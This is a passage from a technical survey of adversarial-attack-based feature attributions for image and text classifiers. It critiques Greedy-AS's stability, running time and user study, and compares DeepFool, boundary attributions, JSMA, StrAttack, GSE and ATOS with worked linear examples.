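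The worst result concerns stability. Hsieh and colleagues adapted a sensitivity measure that Yeh and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Let Φ(x) be the set of pixels that a method selects for image x, here the top 20 percent. Then:

sensitivity = 1 − the smallest value of |Φ(x′) ∩ Φ(x)| / |Φ(x)| over all images x′ within distance r of x

The published formula has "max" where it should have "min", which must be a slip. The original image lies within distance r of itself, so the largest overlap is always complete, and every method that gives repeatable results would score 0. A score of 0 should mean that the selected set never changes, and a score of 1 should mean that some nearby image gets an entirely different set.

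On MNIST with r = 0.1, Greedy-AS had a sensitivity score of 0.61, and only a random ranking, at 0.85, was worse. The plain gradient scored 0.45 and expected gradients 0.20. Roughly 96 of the about 157 pixels that Greedy-AS selects can therefore drop out after a change too small to matter to a person. The true figure may be higher, because testers usually estimate sensitivity as the largest change across a limited number of random perturbations, as *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes.

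Hsieh and colleagues point out that a useless explanation that never changes would score a perfect 0. They believe Greedy-AS is unstable because the network's decision boundary is unstable, and that a robust model or some averaging would help, but they tested neither idea. Even if they are right, someone who receives a single heat map should not read much into individual pixels.

### Running time

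Hsieh and colleagues report that their method takes 13.6 seconds to produce an explanation on MNIST and 136 seconds on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the plain gradient takes 0.02 seconds and SHAP takes 112 seconds.

The reported 136 seconds seems too short for the settings the paper describes. With 100 attack steps each, the 20,000 robustness measurements require two million gradient computations, before counting the binary search. That would be about 15,000 a second, far more than a ResNet should manage on the paper's GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The timed runs probably used lighter settings or stopped most attacks early.

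Other researchers found the method much slower. Fel and colleagues timed 100 ImageNet explanations. Greedy-AS took 180,056 seconds in total, or about half an hour per image, according to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which repeats their results. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues report in *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) that they had to reduce the default number of samples for the method to finish within hours. They could not use it on chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for a ResNet.

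### Agreement with people

For the text classifier, Hsieh and colleagues ran a user study with 30 sentences and a convenience sample of 30 people with a computer science background. Participants saw sentences with their correct topics and marked the five to seven words in each that they thought most relevant to the topic. Every sentence received ten sets of marks, and the most frequently marked words became the answer key. Hsieh and colleagues then calculated the share of each method's top-ranked words that appeared in the key, first for the top word alone, then for the top two, and so on up to the top five.

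The average of those shares, called mean average precision, was 0.76 for Greedy-AS, 0.73 for expected gradients, 0.71 for the plain gradient and 0.25 for a random ranking. For the top word alone, Greedy-AS scored 0.83, behind expected gradients at 0.90 and Anchor, a method that usually selects only one word, at 0.93. With only 30 sentences, the gap between 0.76 and 0.73 is weak evidence that Greedy-AS ranks words better than expected gradients.

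Hsieh and colleagues treat the result as further evidence that Greedy-AS finds the words responsible for the prediction, provided that people can identify those words. The study gives no evidence that they can. Participants marked the words that suggested the correct topic to them, without seeing what the model predicted or how it behaved. If a classifier recognised sports questions by a quirk of punctuation, an accurate explanation would highlight the punctuation and score badly.

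In *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) distinguish plausible explanations, which agree with human judgement, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its prediction. The user study measures plausibility. Measuring faithfulness directly requires a model whose reasons the tester already knows, for instance because the tester planted them.

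### Later comparisons

The fullest rerun of Greedy-AS comes from Fel and colleagues, who compared it with their own method, EVA, and up to nine others on MNIST, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. It again came first in the freeing test on all three. On MNIST it scored 0.061 against 0.069 for EVA, and on ImageNet 0.612 against 0.758. (Their scale differs from that of Hsieh and colleagues.)

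Fel and colleagues' insertion and deletion results contradict the original paper, although both studies used random reference values. On MNIST, Greedy-AS came last in both tests. Integrated gradients, which Greedy-AS had beaten comfortably in the original experiments, did better on both insertion (0.615 against 0.497) and deletion (0.209 against 0.260, where lower is better). On ImageNet, Greedy-AS came last on insertion and ninth of eleven on deletion.

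Several differences could explain this. Fel and colleagues used different networks, ranked the cells of a 12-by-12 grid instead of single pixels, and ran Greedy-AS with 1,000 sampled subsets per round instead of 5,000. Both they and Hsieh and colleagues were also promoting their own methods. No one has tested which difference matters, so the claim that Greedy-AS does well on tests it doesn't optimise remains in doubt.

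Kiourti and colleagues compared well-trained networks with networks they had stopped training early. The freeing scores differed substantially between the two. They consider this a flaw in the measure because they want a score that reflects the weaknesses of the explanation method, not those of the network. The objection is only partly fair to Hsieh and colleagues, whose measure describes a particular network's decision boundary and so has to depend on the network. But because of that dependence, scores from different networks can't be compared.

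On text, Yin and colleagues applied the freeing test to BERT, a widely used language model, and to a BiLSTM, the type of network Hsieh and colleagues had used. Instead of Greedy-AS, they ran their own method, VaPGD, which takes less computation. It attacks the whole sentence once and ranks words by how far their embeddings move. For BERT on film reviews, VaPGD needed a perturbation of 0.542, compared with 0.546 for the plain gradient and 0.853 for a random ranking. The gradient therefore performs well on other models, as it did in the original experiments, and Greedy-AS's computationally intensive search may add little for short texts.

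When Yin and colleagues deleted words instead, the methods ranked differently. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, scored 0.562 and VaPGD scored 0.373 (higher is better). One of their examples shows why the tests can disagree. In a review that the model classifies as positive, deleting the word "hate" makes little difference, so the deletion test doesn't count it as important. The freeing test does, because pushing the word toward a more negative verb might turn the prediction negative.

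### The targeted version

All the scores above are for untargeted explanations. For targeted ones, Hsieh and colleagues offer only pictures of MNIST digits. Besides the 7 explained against 9 and 2, they show a 2 explained against 0 and 7 and a 6 against 4 and 2, with heat maps from LRP and from Oramas and colleagues alongside for visual comparison. Hsieh and colleagues' conference slides show four digits with two targets each. There are no targeted explanations of photographs or text.

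The pictures show that the highlighted pixels can change with the target in a way that makes sense to a reader, but a few published examples can't show how often this happens. Judging the pictures by eye also has the same weakness as the user study, because a reader approves of a heat map that matches their own idea of what separates a 7 from a 9, regardless of what the network uses.

Hsieh and colleagues could easily have scored their targeted explanations. The targeted restricted robustness r_t(S) applies to any set of pixels, so they could have used it to compare their targeted ranking with their untargeted one, and with a simple ranking by the gradient of the margin between y and t. The comparison with the untargeted ranking would have shown whether choosing a target helps to reach t. Fel and colleagues also present their targeted explanations only as MNIST pictures, without a score.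 Scores are available for the targeted explanations of ViTaX, a later method that uses a verifier.

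## What does the feature set say about the decision boundary?

Each possible input is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class, separated by the decision boundary. An attack that may change only the features in S stays within a slice of the space that passes through x. The slice is a line if S has one feature and a plane if S has two. The targeted restricted robustness r_t(S) is the distance from x to the nearest point in the slice that lies in the region for class t.

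A low r_t(S) means that the region for t is close to x along some direction that changes only the features in S. It gives no information about the region's size or the boundary elsewhere.

### Distance in a linear classifier

The distance has a simple formula for a two-class classifier with a linear margin. Let M be the current margin, and let w_i be the weight of feature i, which is how much the margin rises when that feature rises by 1. A perturbation δ limited to S changes the margin by the sum of w_i · δ_i over the features in S. To change the prediction, the attack must bring that sum down to −M.

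Under the ℓ2 norm, the most efficient perturbation moves each feature in proportion to its weight, in the direction that lowers the margin. A perturbation of length r then lowers the margin by r · ‖w_S‖, and no other perturbation of that length does better. Here ‖w_S‖ is the length of the weight vector restricted to S, the square root of the sum of the squared weights in S. Setting the reduction equal to M gives:

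r(S) = M / ‖w_S‖

The formula does not account for limits on feature values. If a pixel in S reaches 0 or 1 before the input gets to the boundary, the other pixels have to change more, and the true distance is greater than the formula gives.

In this simple case, the best set of K features is the K with the largest absolute weights, so there is no need to search through sets. The freeing and fixing tests also agree. The squared weights inside and outside S always add up to the same total, so the set that brings the boundary closest when the attack can change only those features also keeps the boundary farthest away when the attack can't change them. The tests disagreed about the three-pixel classifier because it had two separate routes to t, which a single flat boundary can't have.

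The formula may also explain why the plain gradient did so well in Hsieh and colleagues' tests. In a linear model, the gradient of the margin is the list of weights, so the closer a network is to linear around an input, the closer a ranking by that gradient comes to the best possible ranking. The match is only approximate because they tested the gradient of the class score, not of the margin.

### Beating y is not the same as being predicted t

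With more than two classes, the formula can mislead. Suppose a linear classifier has four features and three classes (y, t and u). The margin of y over t is 5, with weights (3, −4, 0, 1). The margin of y over u is 4.5, with weights (0, −5, 1, 0). A negative weight means the margin shrinks as the feature increases.

Changing feature 1 alone moves the input to t after a change of 5/3, or about 1.67. The weight vector for features 1 and 2 has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so changing both reaches t at a distance of 5/5 = 1.00. The attack lowers feature 1 by 0.6 and raises feature 2 by 0.8. This also cuts the margin over u to 0.5, but t's score passes y's before u's does.

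No change to feature 2 alone makes the model predict t, although feature 2 seems a better choice than feature 1 because raising it by 1.25 closes the gap between y and t. When feature 2 is raised, u catches up with y at 0.9, and raising it further increases the lead of u over t. Lowering feature 2 eventually puts t ahead of u, but it also increases the lead of y over both.

| Features the attack may change | Distance at which t draws level with y | Distance to a prediction of t | Distance to any other prediction |
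|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 (t) |
| 2 | 1.25 | impossible | 0.90 (u) |
| 3 | impossible | impossible | 4.50 (u) |
| 4 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 (t) |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 (u) |
| 2 and 3 | 1.25 | 2.15 | 0.88 (u) |

Feature 3 has no weight in the margin between y and t, yet it can help the attack reach t. Raising it lowers u relative to the other two classes, so an attack that raises feature 2 by 1.25 and feature 3 by 1.75 reaches t at a distance of 2.15. A heat map of the gradient of the y–t margin would rank feature 2 first and omit feature 3, because it would show only which features narrow the gap between y and t. It would therefore miss that feature 3 can help produce a prediction of t by lowering u.

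With more than two classes, M / ‖w_S‖ is therefore only a lower bound on r_t(S). PGD can account for a third class u because its loss for t includes such classes, but an attack that lowered only z_y − z_t could end in the region classified as u.

An untargeted attack on a linear classifier doesn't have this difficulty. *DeepFool* (2015), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, describes the region for y as a polyhedron whose flat faces each separate y from one rival. It computes the distance to each face from the formula above and takes the smallest. That answer is exact, because the shortest path to the nearest face can't cross another face first. In the example, the nearest face belongs to u, at a distance of 0.88 when all four features may change. Changing feature 2 alone reaches that face at a distance of 0.90. An explanation limited to one feature would therefore use feature 2 for the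 untargeted attack, but feature 1 for the attack aimed at t.

### Units and norms

Now suppose we record feature 4 in units ten times larger, such as centimeters instead of millimeters. Its values become ten times smaller, so its weight in the margin over t rises from 1 to 10. Its distance to t falls from 5 to 0.5, which makes it the most important feature, ahead even of features 1 and 2 together, although the model still makes the same prediction for every case.

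Attributions that multiply a slope by the difference from a reference value, such as integrated gradients, don't depend on the units. If a feature is measured in a unit ten times larger, the slope becomes ten times larger and the difference ten times smaller, so their product stays the same. The restricted attack needs no reference value, but its result depends on the units. This matters little for images, because all pixels share a scale. For a table with columns for age and income, someone has to decide how many dollars count as much as one year. It is common to divide each column by its standard deviation, but another convention could produce a different explanation of the same model.

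The norm has a similar influence. Under an ℓ∞ limit, every feature in S may move by the full amount r, so the margin falls by r times the sum of the absolute weights. The distance is then:

r(S) = M / (the sum of |w_i| over the features in S)

In a linear classifier with two classes, the K features with the largest weights still form the best set under either norm. The norm matters when an explanation ranks groups of features, such as image patches or whole words. Suppose the margin is 5 and two patches have nine pixels each. In patch A, one pixel has a weight of 4 and the others have a weight of 0. In patch B, all nine pixels have a weight of 1. Under ℓ2, the distance to the boundary is 1.25 for A and 1.67 for B, so A is more important. Under ℓ∞, the distance is 1.25 for A and 0.56 for B, so B is more important.

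The ℓ0 norm can also reverse the order. In the three-pixel classifier, the smallest change that reaches t under ℓ0 alters only pixel c, while the smallest under ℓ2 alters a and b. A feature set reported without its norm is therefore incomplete.

### When the boundary curves

A neural network's margin is nearly linear over short distances, and the DeepFool attack uses this repeatedly. At the current point, it computes the class scores and their gradients and treats them as those of a linear classifier. It moves to the nearest face of the resulting polyhedron, computes new gradients there and repeats the step until the prediction changes. Because this often ends exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues enlarge the final perturbation by 2 percent to push the input across.

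For a small network on MNIST, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20 percent of the length of the image vector, compared with 25 percent for the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues and 100 percent for the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the averages were 0.19 percent for DeepFool and 4.7 percent for the one-step attack. Curvature accounts for only part of the difference, because the one-step attack moves every pixel by the same amount, which is inefficient under ℓ2 even for a linear classifier, and the comparison used one perturbation size for all images.

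DeepFool doesn't always find the smallest perturbation. Suppose the margin depends on a single feature v as 4 − v², and v starts at 1. The margin is 3 and its slope is −2, so the first step raises v by 1.5, to 2.5. This changes the prediction, so DeepFool stops, but raising v by 1 would have been enough. Like PGD, DeepFool gives only an upper limit on the distance to the decision boundary.

Curvature can also change which feature is most important. Many image networks consist largely of ReLUs, simple units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space, but its weights change from one region to the next. Suppose the margin is 3 and two features, a and b, affect it as follows:

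- Raising a lowers the margin by 2 per unit, but has no further effect after the first unit.
- Raising b lowers the margin by 1 per unit for the first half unit and by 6 per unit after that.

A linear estimate from the gradient at the input puts the boundary 1.5 away along a and 3 away along b. But changing a alone never reaches the boundary, while changing b alone reaches it at 0.92. An attack that takes many small steps along b would reach the boundary, but a heat map of the gradient would highlight a more than b.

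The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) points out that DeepFool, as published, can't target a chosen class. Someone could modify it to move toward the face between y and t at every step, but it would then have to check for a third class such as u.

### One stretch of boundary, near one input

In a two-class linear classifier, the best feature set is the same for every input because the weights are the same everywhere. When the boundary is curved, the weights vary from place to place, so a feature set describes only the part of the boundary near the input being studied.

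Two almost identical inputs can therefore have different sets. Suppose a model predicts t as soon as either a or b reaches 0.5. For an input with a = 0.01 and b = 0, the best single feature is a, at a distance of 0.49. For an input with a = 0 and b = 0.01, it is b. This may be part of the reason for Greedy-AS's poor sensitivity score of 0.61. (If a and b both start at 0, either is an equally good answer.)

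Gradients have the same problem. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a small two-input ReLU network. Neighboring points on opposite sides of a ridge in the score have gradients in clearly different directions, even though the model assigns them to the same class. Wang and colleagues prove that averaging the gradient over random noise around the input limits how fast the explanation can change with the input, and that more noise lowers the limit.

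In an untargeted attack, the part of the boundary that the attack reaches also depends on which classes the model was trained on. Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, ran such an attack on an ImageNet photograph of a convertible. The attack changed the prediction to "sports car" and altered the doors more than the wheels, which the two kinds of car have in common. Blurring the doors also changed the prediction to "sports car". A model trained only on cars and boats would have had a different boundary near the same photograph, and the doors might not have mattered. The example is a single picture, and Rahnama and Tseng don't report the effect of blurring the wheels instead.

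### Does a short distance mean that the model uses the feature?

The best evidence on this point comes from experiments that controlled what the network could learn. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) measured distances to the decision boundary with a version of DeepFool restricted to chosen directions. These distances are the same as the untargeted restricted robustness described earlier, except that a direction may combine many features.

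In one experiment, the inputs had 100 features, but the two classes differed along only one direction, and everything else was noise. The network classified the test data perfectly. Its boundary lay at a median distance of 2.5 along the informative direction. The distance rose to 12.4 when the attack could use every direction except that one, and to 102 when it could use only three of the uninformative directions.

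Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then turned to images, using spatial frequencies as directions. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across an image, and high frequencies are fine detail. For networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet, the boundary was close along low frequencies and far along high ones. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in the images and trained new networks, the distances largely swapped too, so the pattern came from the data and not merely from the design of the network.

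For CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across the frequencies. Removing the high frequencies from the training images moved the boundary farther away along those frequencies, but lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by only about 3 percentage points. The original network was only 27 percent accurate on the filtered images. Together, these experiments are good evidence that a short distance to the boundary in some direction reflects information the network learned to use there.

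A long distance along single features is harder to interpret. In the 100-feature experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues rotated the data, so the informative direction was a mixture of features. In a linear classifier with equal weights on 100 features, reaching the boundary by changing one feature takes ten times the distance needed when all 100 change together, so every feature looks unimportant alone. The same problem appeared in their image measurements, where the differences in distance disappeared when they used random directions instead of frequencies.

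r(S) also depends on the size of the set. With equal weights, a random 20 percent of the features reaches the boundary at √5, or about 2.2, times the full distance. For curved boundaries, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) derives related limits that depend on the curvature and on how many directions the attack may use. A low r(S) is therefore notable only if it is well below the result for random sets of the same size.

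The distances to the boundary are specific to one trained network. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 network, replaced 100 of its training images with adversarially perturbed copies, kept the original labels and trained it a little further. Accuracy stayed at 90 percent, but around those 100 images the boundary moved much farther away in the direction of the old perturbations. Two equally accurate networks can therefore have different explanations for the same image.

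### Taking the gradient at the boundary

If the gradient at the input can misrepresent the boundary, a natural remedy is to compute it at the boundary instead. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) call such explanations boundary attributions in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. A linear classifier's weights form the normal vector, the direction perpendicular to its boundary, and Wang and colleagues argue that this vector is the only faithful explanation of the classification.

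They define two versions. Both begin with an untargeted attack that looks for x′, the nearest input with a different prediction.

- The boundary-based saliency map is the gradient of the score for y at x′ instead of at x.
- Boundary-based integrated gradients (BIG) is the integrated gradients method with x′ as the reference input.

BIG therefore replaces an arbitrary black image with a point determined by the model's boundary. In the four-feature example, the smallest perturbation that reaches t when all features can change has a length of 0.98. BIG would divide the 5-point margin over t into 1.73 for feature 1, 3.08 for feature 2, 0 for feature 3 and 0.19 for feature 4. Feature 2 gets the largest share even though changing it alone can't reach t, because BIG credits each feature for its part in a joint change.

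The boundary-based saliency map has a flaw when there are more than two classes. It uses the gradient of z_y alone, but the normal of the boundary between y and t is the gradient of the margin, z_y − z_t. The two gradients can point in different directions, and the margin's is the relevant one for a question about y and t. Wang and colleagues didn't test a targeted version, though it would require only an x′ on the boundary with t.

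Their theory concerns when the ordinary gradient is good enough. Suppose that, between x and x′, the gradient differs from its value at x by at most λ times the distance from x. Then the gradients at x and x′ differ by at most λ · ‖x − x′‖. This follows almost directly from the assumption. Only experiments can show whether λ is small enough in real networks.

In a standard ImageNet ResNet50, the average ℓ2 difference between the gradient at the input and the gradient at the boundary was 8.48. In one trained to resist ℓ2 perturbations of size 3, it was 0.41. On CIFAR-10, the difference fell from 59.96 in the standard network to 1.23 in the robust one. Wang and colleagues conclude that gradients in robust models are more faithful to the nearby boundary. This is plausible, but the difference would also fall if robust training only made all gradients smaller. Comparing the angles between the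 gradients would have shown whether their directions were closer too.

The search for x′ is another weak point. Wang and colleagues combined several attacks and kept the closest result, but the search succeeded on only 72.1 percent of images for the standard ImageNet network. For the others, the method used the last point PGD reached, which was still on the original side of the boundary. On CIFAR-10, adding Carlini and Wagner's attack to PGD cut the average distance from 0.412 to 0.120. Much of that gap probably arose because they ran PGD at only five sizes, the smallest 0.2. Hsieh and colleagues' binary search should reduce this problem.

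Wang and colleagues compared explanations on 1,500 ImageNet photographs in which people had drawn a box around the object. One score is the share of all positive importance that falls inside the box. Another is the share of the importance inside the box that is positive instead of negative.

| Method | Positive importance inside the box, standard | Same, robust | Share inside the box that is positive, standard | Same, robust |
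|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the input | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient at the boundary | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gradient averaged over noise | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| BIG | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

Taking the gradient at the boundary made no difference to either score. Wang and colleagues infer that one segment of the boundary isn't enough and that BIG does better because it combines several. On the standard network, however, BIG's share of positive importance inside the box was no better than that of the noise-averaged gradient. BIG had a clear advantage on this score only on the robust network.

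BIG's much higher share of positive values is less impressive than it looks, because the attack moves each feature in the direction that lowers the score for y. The product of that movement and the slope is therefore usually positive for pixels both inside and outside the box. In a linear classifier with two classes, every BIG value for the margin is M · w_i² / ‖w‖², which can't be negative.

The boxes also mark where people see the object, but the network may rely on other parts of the image, so both scores have the same weakness as the user study on Greedy-AS. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many boxes are too large or miss relevant objects.

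## Can the attack choose the features by itself?

Greedy-AS attacks thousands of candidate feature sets to find a good one. The alternative is a single targeted attack that may change any feature but pays a price for each one. The explanation is then the set S of features that the attack changed. In its simplest form, the attack minimises:

L(x + δ, t) + λ · ‖δ‖₀

The first term is the loss for the target class t, the second counts the changed features, and λ is the penalty for each changed feature.

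The penalty for each changed pixel can determine the explanation. The three-pixel classifier described earlier switches to t after a change of length 0.5 to pixels a and b, or a change of 0.9 to pixel c alone. If the attack minimizes the length plus a penalty of λ for each changed pixel, the totals are 0.5 + 2λ for the first change and 0.9 + λ for the second. The attack therefore selects a and b if λ is below 0.4, and c if λ is above 0.4.

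The count is also hard to minimise by following gradients. It jumps by one as soon as a pixel changes at all, then stays the same however much more the pixel changes, so its slope doesn't show how to reduce it. Attacks that minimise the count either pick pixels one after another or replace the count with a smoother function.

### Picking pixels by their slopes

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, took the first approach with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). The Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the effect of each pixel on each class score. From this table, JSMA scores every pixel i that it might brighten:

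score of i = (slope of z_t) · |sum of the slopes of all other class scores|

A pixel's score is zero if brightening it would lower z_t or raise the total of the other classes' scores. A second version of the rule, with the signs reversed, finds pixels to darken.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs instead. Suppose that as one pixel brightens, z_t changes with slope 5 and the sum of the other scores with slope 0.1. For a second pixel, the slopes are −0.5 and −6. Neither pixel qualifies alone, but their slopes add up to 4.5 and −5.9, which makes them a strong pair. An MNIST image has 306,936 pairs to compare. JSMA turns the best pair fully white, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the network predicts t. It never undoes a choice, so a poor early pick stays in the explanation.

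The rule also treats all classes other than t the same. When the attack moves a 7 toward "9", lowering the score for "5" counts as much as lowering the score for "7", even if "5" was never a likely prediction. Some of the chosen pixels may therefore have little to do with the difference between a 7 and a 9.

Papernot and colleagues attacked 30,000 MNIST digits, targeting each of the other nine classes in turn. The attack succeeded 97.1 percent of the time and changed an average of 32 pixels, or 4.02 percent of the image. The version that darkens pixels succeeded only 64.7 percent of the time.

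They also showed altered digits to people recruited online. When the attack had changed less than 14.29 percent of the pixels, participants named the original digit 90 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent for unaltered images. This is a success for an attacker but a problem for someone who wants an explanation, because changing the 32 pixels makes the network, but not a person, read the 7 as a 9.

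### Turning the attack into a counterfactual

Schut, Costabello and colleagues adapted JSMA so that its results would look like members of the target class (*Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, 2021). They want a counterfactual to be realistic and unambiguous. For example, rebuilding a garage as 100 small rooms is an unrealistic way to raise a house's price, and a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous.

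Schut and colleagues use the classifier's uncertainty to estimate whether an input is realistic and unambiguous. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data near an input, so it should be low for realistic inputs. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from classes that overlap in the data, so it should be low for unambiguous inputs. To measure both on MNIST, they train 50 networks and average their probabilities. The entropy of the average, −Σ p log p, rises with either kind of uncertainty.

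When the average probability of t reaches 1, the entropy and the loss for t are both zero. Schut and colleagues therefore drop the entropy from the objective and minimise only the loss. In practice they stop at a probability of 0.99. With ten classes, the entropy is then at most about 0.08, out of a possible 2.30.

Low entropy indicates realism only if the networks' predictions are uncertain for unfamiliar inputs, and a single ordinary network's predictions often aren't. On measurements of breast tumours, the prediction entropy of an ensemble of 50 networks trained on adversarial examples separated real samples from random numbers, but that of a single ordinary network didn't.

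The search differs from JSMA in three ways:

- It picks the pixel with the steepest slope of the average loss, without the two-part rule.
- It moves that pixel by only 0.2, in the direction that lowers the loss, and may return to it up to five times. (The published pseudocode has the sign reversed.)
- It continues past the decision boundary until the networks are confident of t.

A user can also lock features that can't change, such as the location of a house.

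To score realism, Schut and colleagues used two autoencoders, networks that learn to compress and rebuild their inputs, one trained on class t and the other on class y. The score is the first network's error divided by the second's, so a lower score means the input looks more like t. On MNIST, their method scored 0.98 and JSMA 1.11, but their method needed a much larger change, equivalent to turning 38 pixels from black to white instead of 14. The scores were 0.89 and 1.06 on the tumour data, and 0.85 and 1.50 on Boston house prices, both times with about twice as much change as JSMA.

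A score of 0.98 is barely below 1, so by this measure the altered digits resembled the target class only slightly more than the original class. The test also excluded hard targets, such as turning a 6 into a 2. The published pictures are more encouraging. To turn a 0 into a 3, the method adds a stroke in the middle and erases part of the left side. The strokes are uneven because the search changes one pixel at a time. Schut and colleagues chose not to ask people to judge the results.

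*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explicitly includes both kinds of uncertainty in the search. The search lowers epistemic uncertainty from the start, but lowers aleatoric uncertainty only once t has a probability of at least 0.5. This order makes sense because any path from y to t has to cross an ambiguous region first.

### Charging for patches instead of pixels

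A list of 32 scattered pixels is short, but a reader can't say what the pixels have in common. The problem is worse in a photograph, because a single pixel shows no recognisable part of an object. A connected patch might cover an ear or a wheel, which a reader can name and check.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, divided the image into square patches and charged the attack for each patch it used. Their method, StrAttack, minimises:

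target loss + γ · ‖δ‖₂² + τ · (the sum over patches G of ‖δ_G‖₂)

Here δ_G is the part of the perturbation inside patch G. A separate constraint limits the change to any single pixel value. The target loss is the gap between the score of the target class t and the highest score among the other classes, so the attack can't stop at an input that the classifier assigns to a third class.

The last term removes the change from whole patches because its norms are not squared. In each round, the program computes the length of the change in every patch and subtracts a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.2, a change of length 1 shrinks to 0.8, and a change of length 0.15 becomes exactly zero. Squared norms would shrink every change in proportion, so none would reach zero.

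Xu and colleagues compared StrAttack with Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, using random target classes. Both attacks succeeded every time. On MNIST, StrAttack changed an average of 119 pixels, compared with 493 for the older attack. On ImageNet, it changed about 52,000 color values (each pixel has three) instead of 263,000, but its changes had a larger ℓ2 norm, 1.06 against 0.68. Those 52,000 values were still about a fifth of the image's total.

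The penalty has to operate during the search. The largest changes from an ordinary attack are usually not sufficient by themselves, because the attack also depends on its many tiny ones. When Xu and colleagues cut the older attack's perturbations down to the same number of changes as StrAttack's, only 6.7 percent still worked.

After finding its patches, StrAttack can run again with all the unchanged pixels held fixed. This second run is a targeted version of the freeing test.

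In some of the pictures, the changes resembled the target class. When the target for a photograph of an ostrich was "unicycle", the altered region resembled the frame of a unicycle. When the target for an image of a 4 was "3", the largest changes traced the shape of a 3.

A fixed grid can cut an object in awkward places. *GSE* (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2023) instead grows the patches during the attack. In the first phase, each pixel has its own penalty for being changed. After each round, the attack lowers the penalty for pixels near those it has already changed and raises it for the rest, so the changes spread outward in clusters. In the second phase, the attack may change only the pixels whose penalty has fallen, and it keeps the ℓ2 norm of the changes small.

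The number of clusters depends on how long the first phase lasts. In one test on ImageNet, 10 rounds gave an average of 16.3 clusters and 100 rounds gave 4.4, though the total number of pixels was similar. A picture with four regions may therefore reflect this setting rather than how the network divides up the image.

### The three terms of ATOS

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, returned to counting patches, with a count that a gradient can follow. Their attack, ATOS (Attack Through Overlapping Sparsity), minimises:

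L(x + δ, t) + λ_s · (smoothed number of changed groups) + λ_∞ · (smoothed size of the largest change)

The first term is the usual loss for t. A group in the second term can be a single value, a whole pixel or a square window. Each group G contributes:

1 − exp( −‖δ_G‖₂² / (2σ²) )

An unchanged group contributes zero, and a changed group contributes an amount that depends on σ. When σ is 1, a change of length 0.3 contributes 0.04 and a change of length 0.6 contributes 0.16, so the term acts like a penalty on squared size. When σ is 0.1, the same changes contribute 0.99 and 1.00, so the term in effect counts the changed groups. ATOS starts with a large σ, which makes the term smooth and easy to minimise, then reduces σ in stages. The perturbation starts out spread across the image and gradually contracts into fewer groups.

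The changes cluster because the windows overlap. With windows of 4 by 4 pixels placed at every position, a pixel away from the edge belongs to 16 windows, and changing it makes all 16 count. Changing the pixel beside it adds only 4 more, because the two share the other 12, while changing a distant pixel adds another 16. The count is therefore lower when the changed pixels are neighbors, and the cluster can have any shape.

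The third term discourages very large changes to single values. Its gradient falls almost entirely on the largest changes. With the published setting, if the two largest are 0.050 and 0.049, nearly all of the gradient falls on the first. Because the term is a penalty rather than a fixed limit, the maximum change can vary between images.

At the end, ATOS rounds every pixel to one of the 256 levels of a normal image file, which turns very small changes into exact zeros. It then checks the prediction again, and if the network doesn't predict t, it increases the weight of the first term and starts over.

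### How few pixels do these attacks need?

Sadiku and colleagues targeted all nine other classes for each CIFAR-10 image and ten random classes for each ImageNet photograph. The table gives the average number of pixels changed, with the success rate in brackets. FWnucl is another grouped attack.

| Network and images | GSE | StrAttack | FWnucl |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 86 (100%) | 231 (100%) | 373 (86%) |
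| ResNet50, ImageNet | 12,014 (100%) | 15,071 (100%) | 19,356 (7%) |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 2,667 (100%) | 8,729 (100%) | 6,002 (11%) |

Heshmati and colleagues used a harder target, the class the network considered least likely:

| Network and images | ATOS | GSE | FWnucl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 52 (100%) | 75 (98.7%) | 182 (14.4%) |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 1,957 (100%) | 2,953 (99.6%) | 15,944 (45.3%) |
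| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 2,644 (100%) | 2,325 (99.7%) | 16,197 (22.5%) |

These runs of ATOS left out the third term. With that term included, ATOS changed 3,455 pixels on ResNet152, while StrAttack, the main comparison, changed 22,894.

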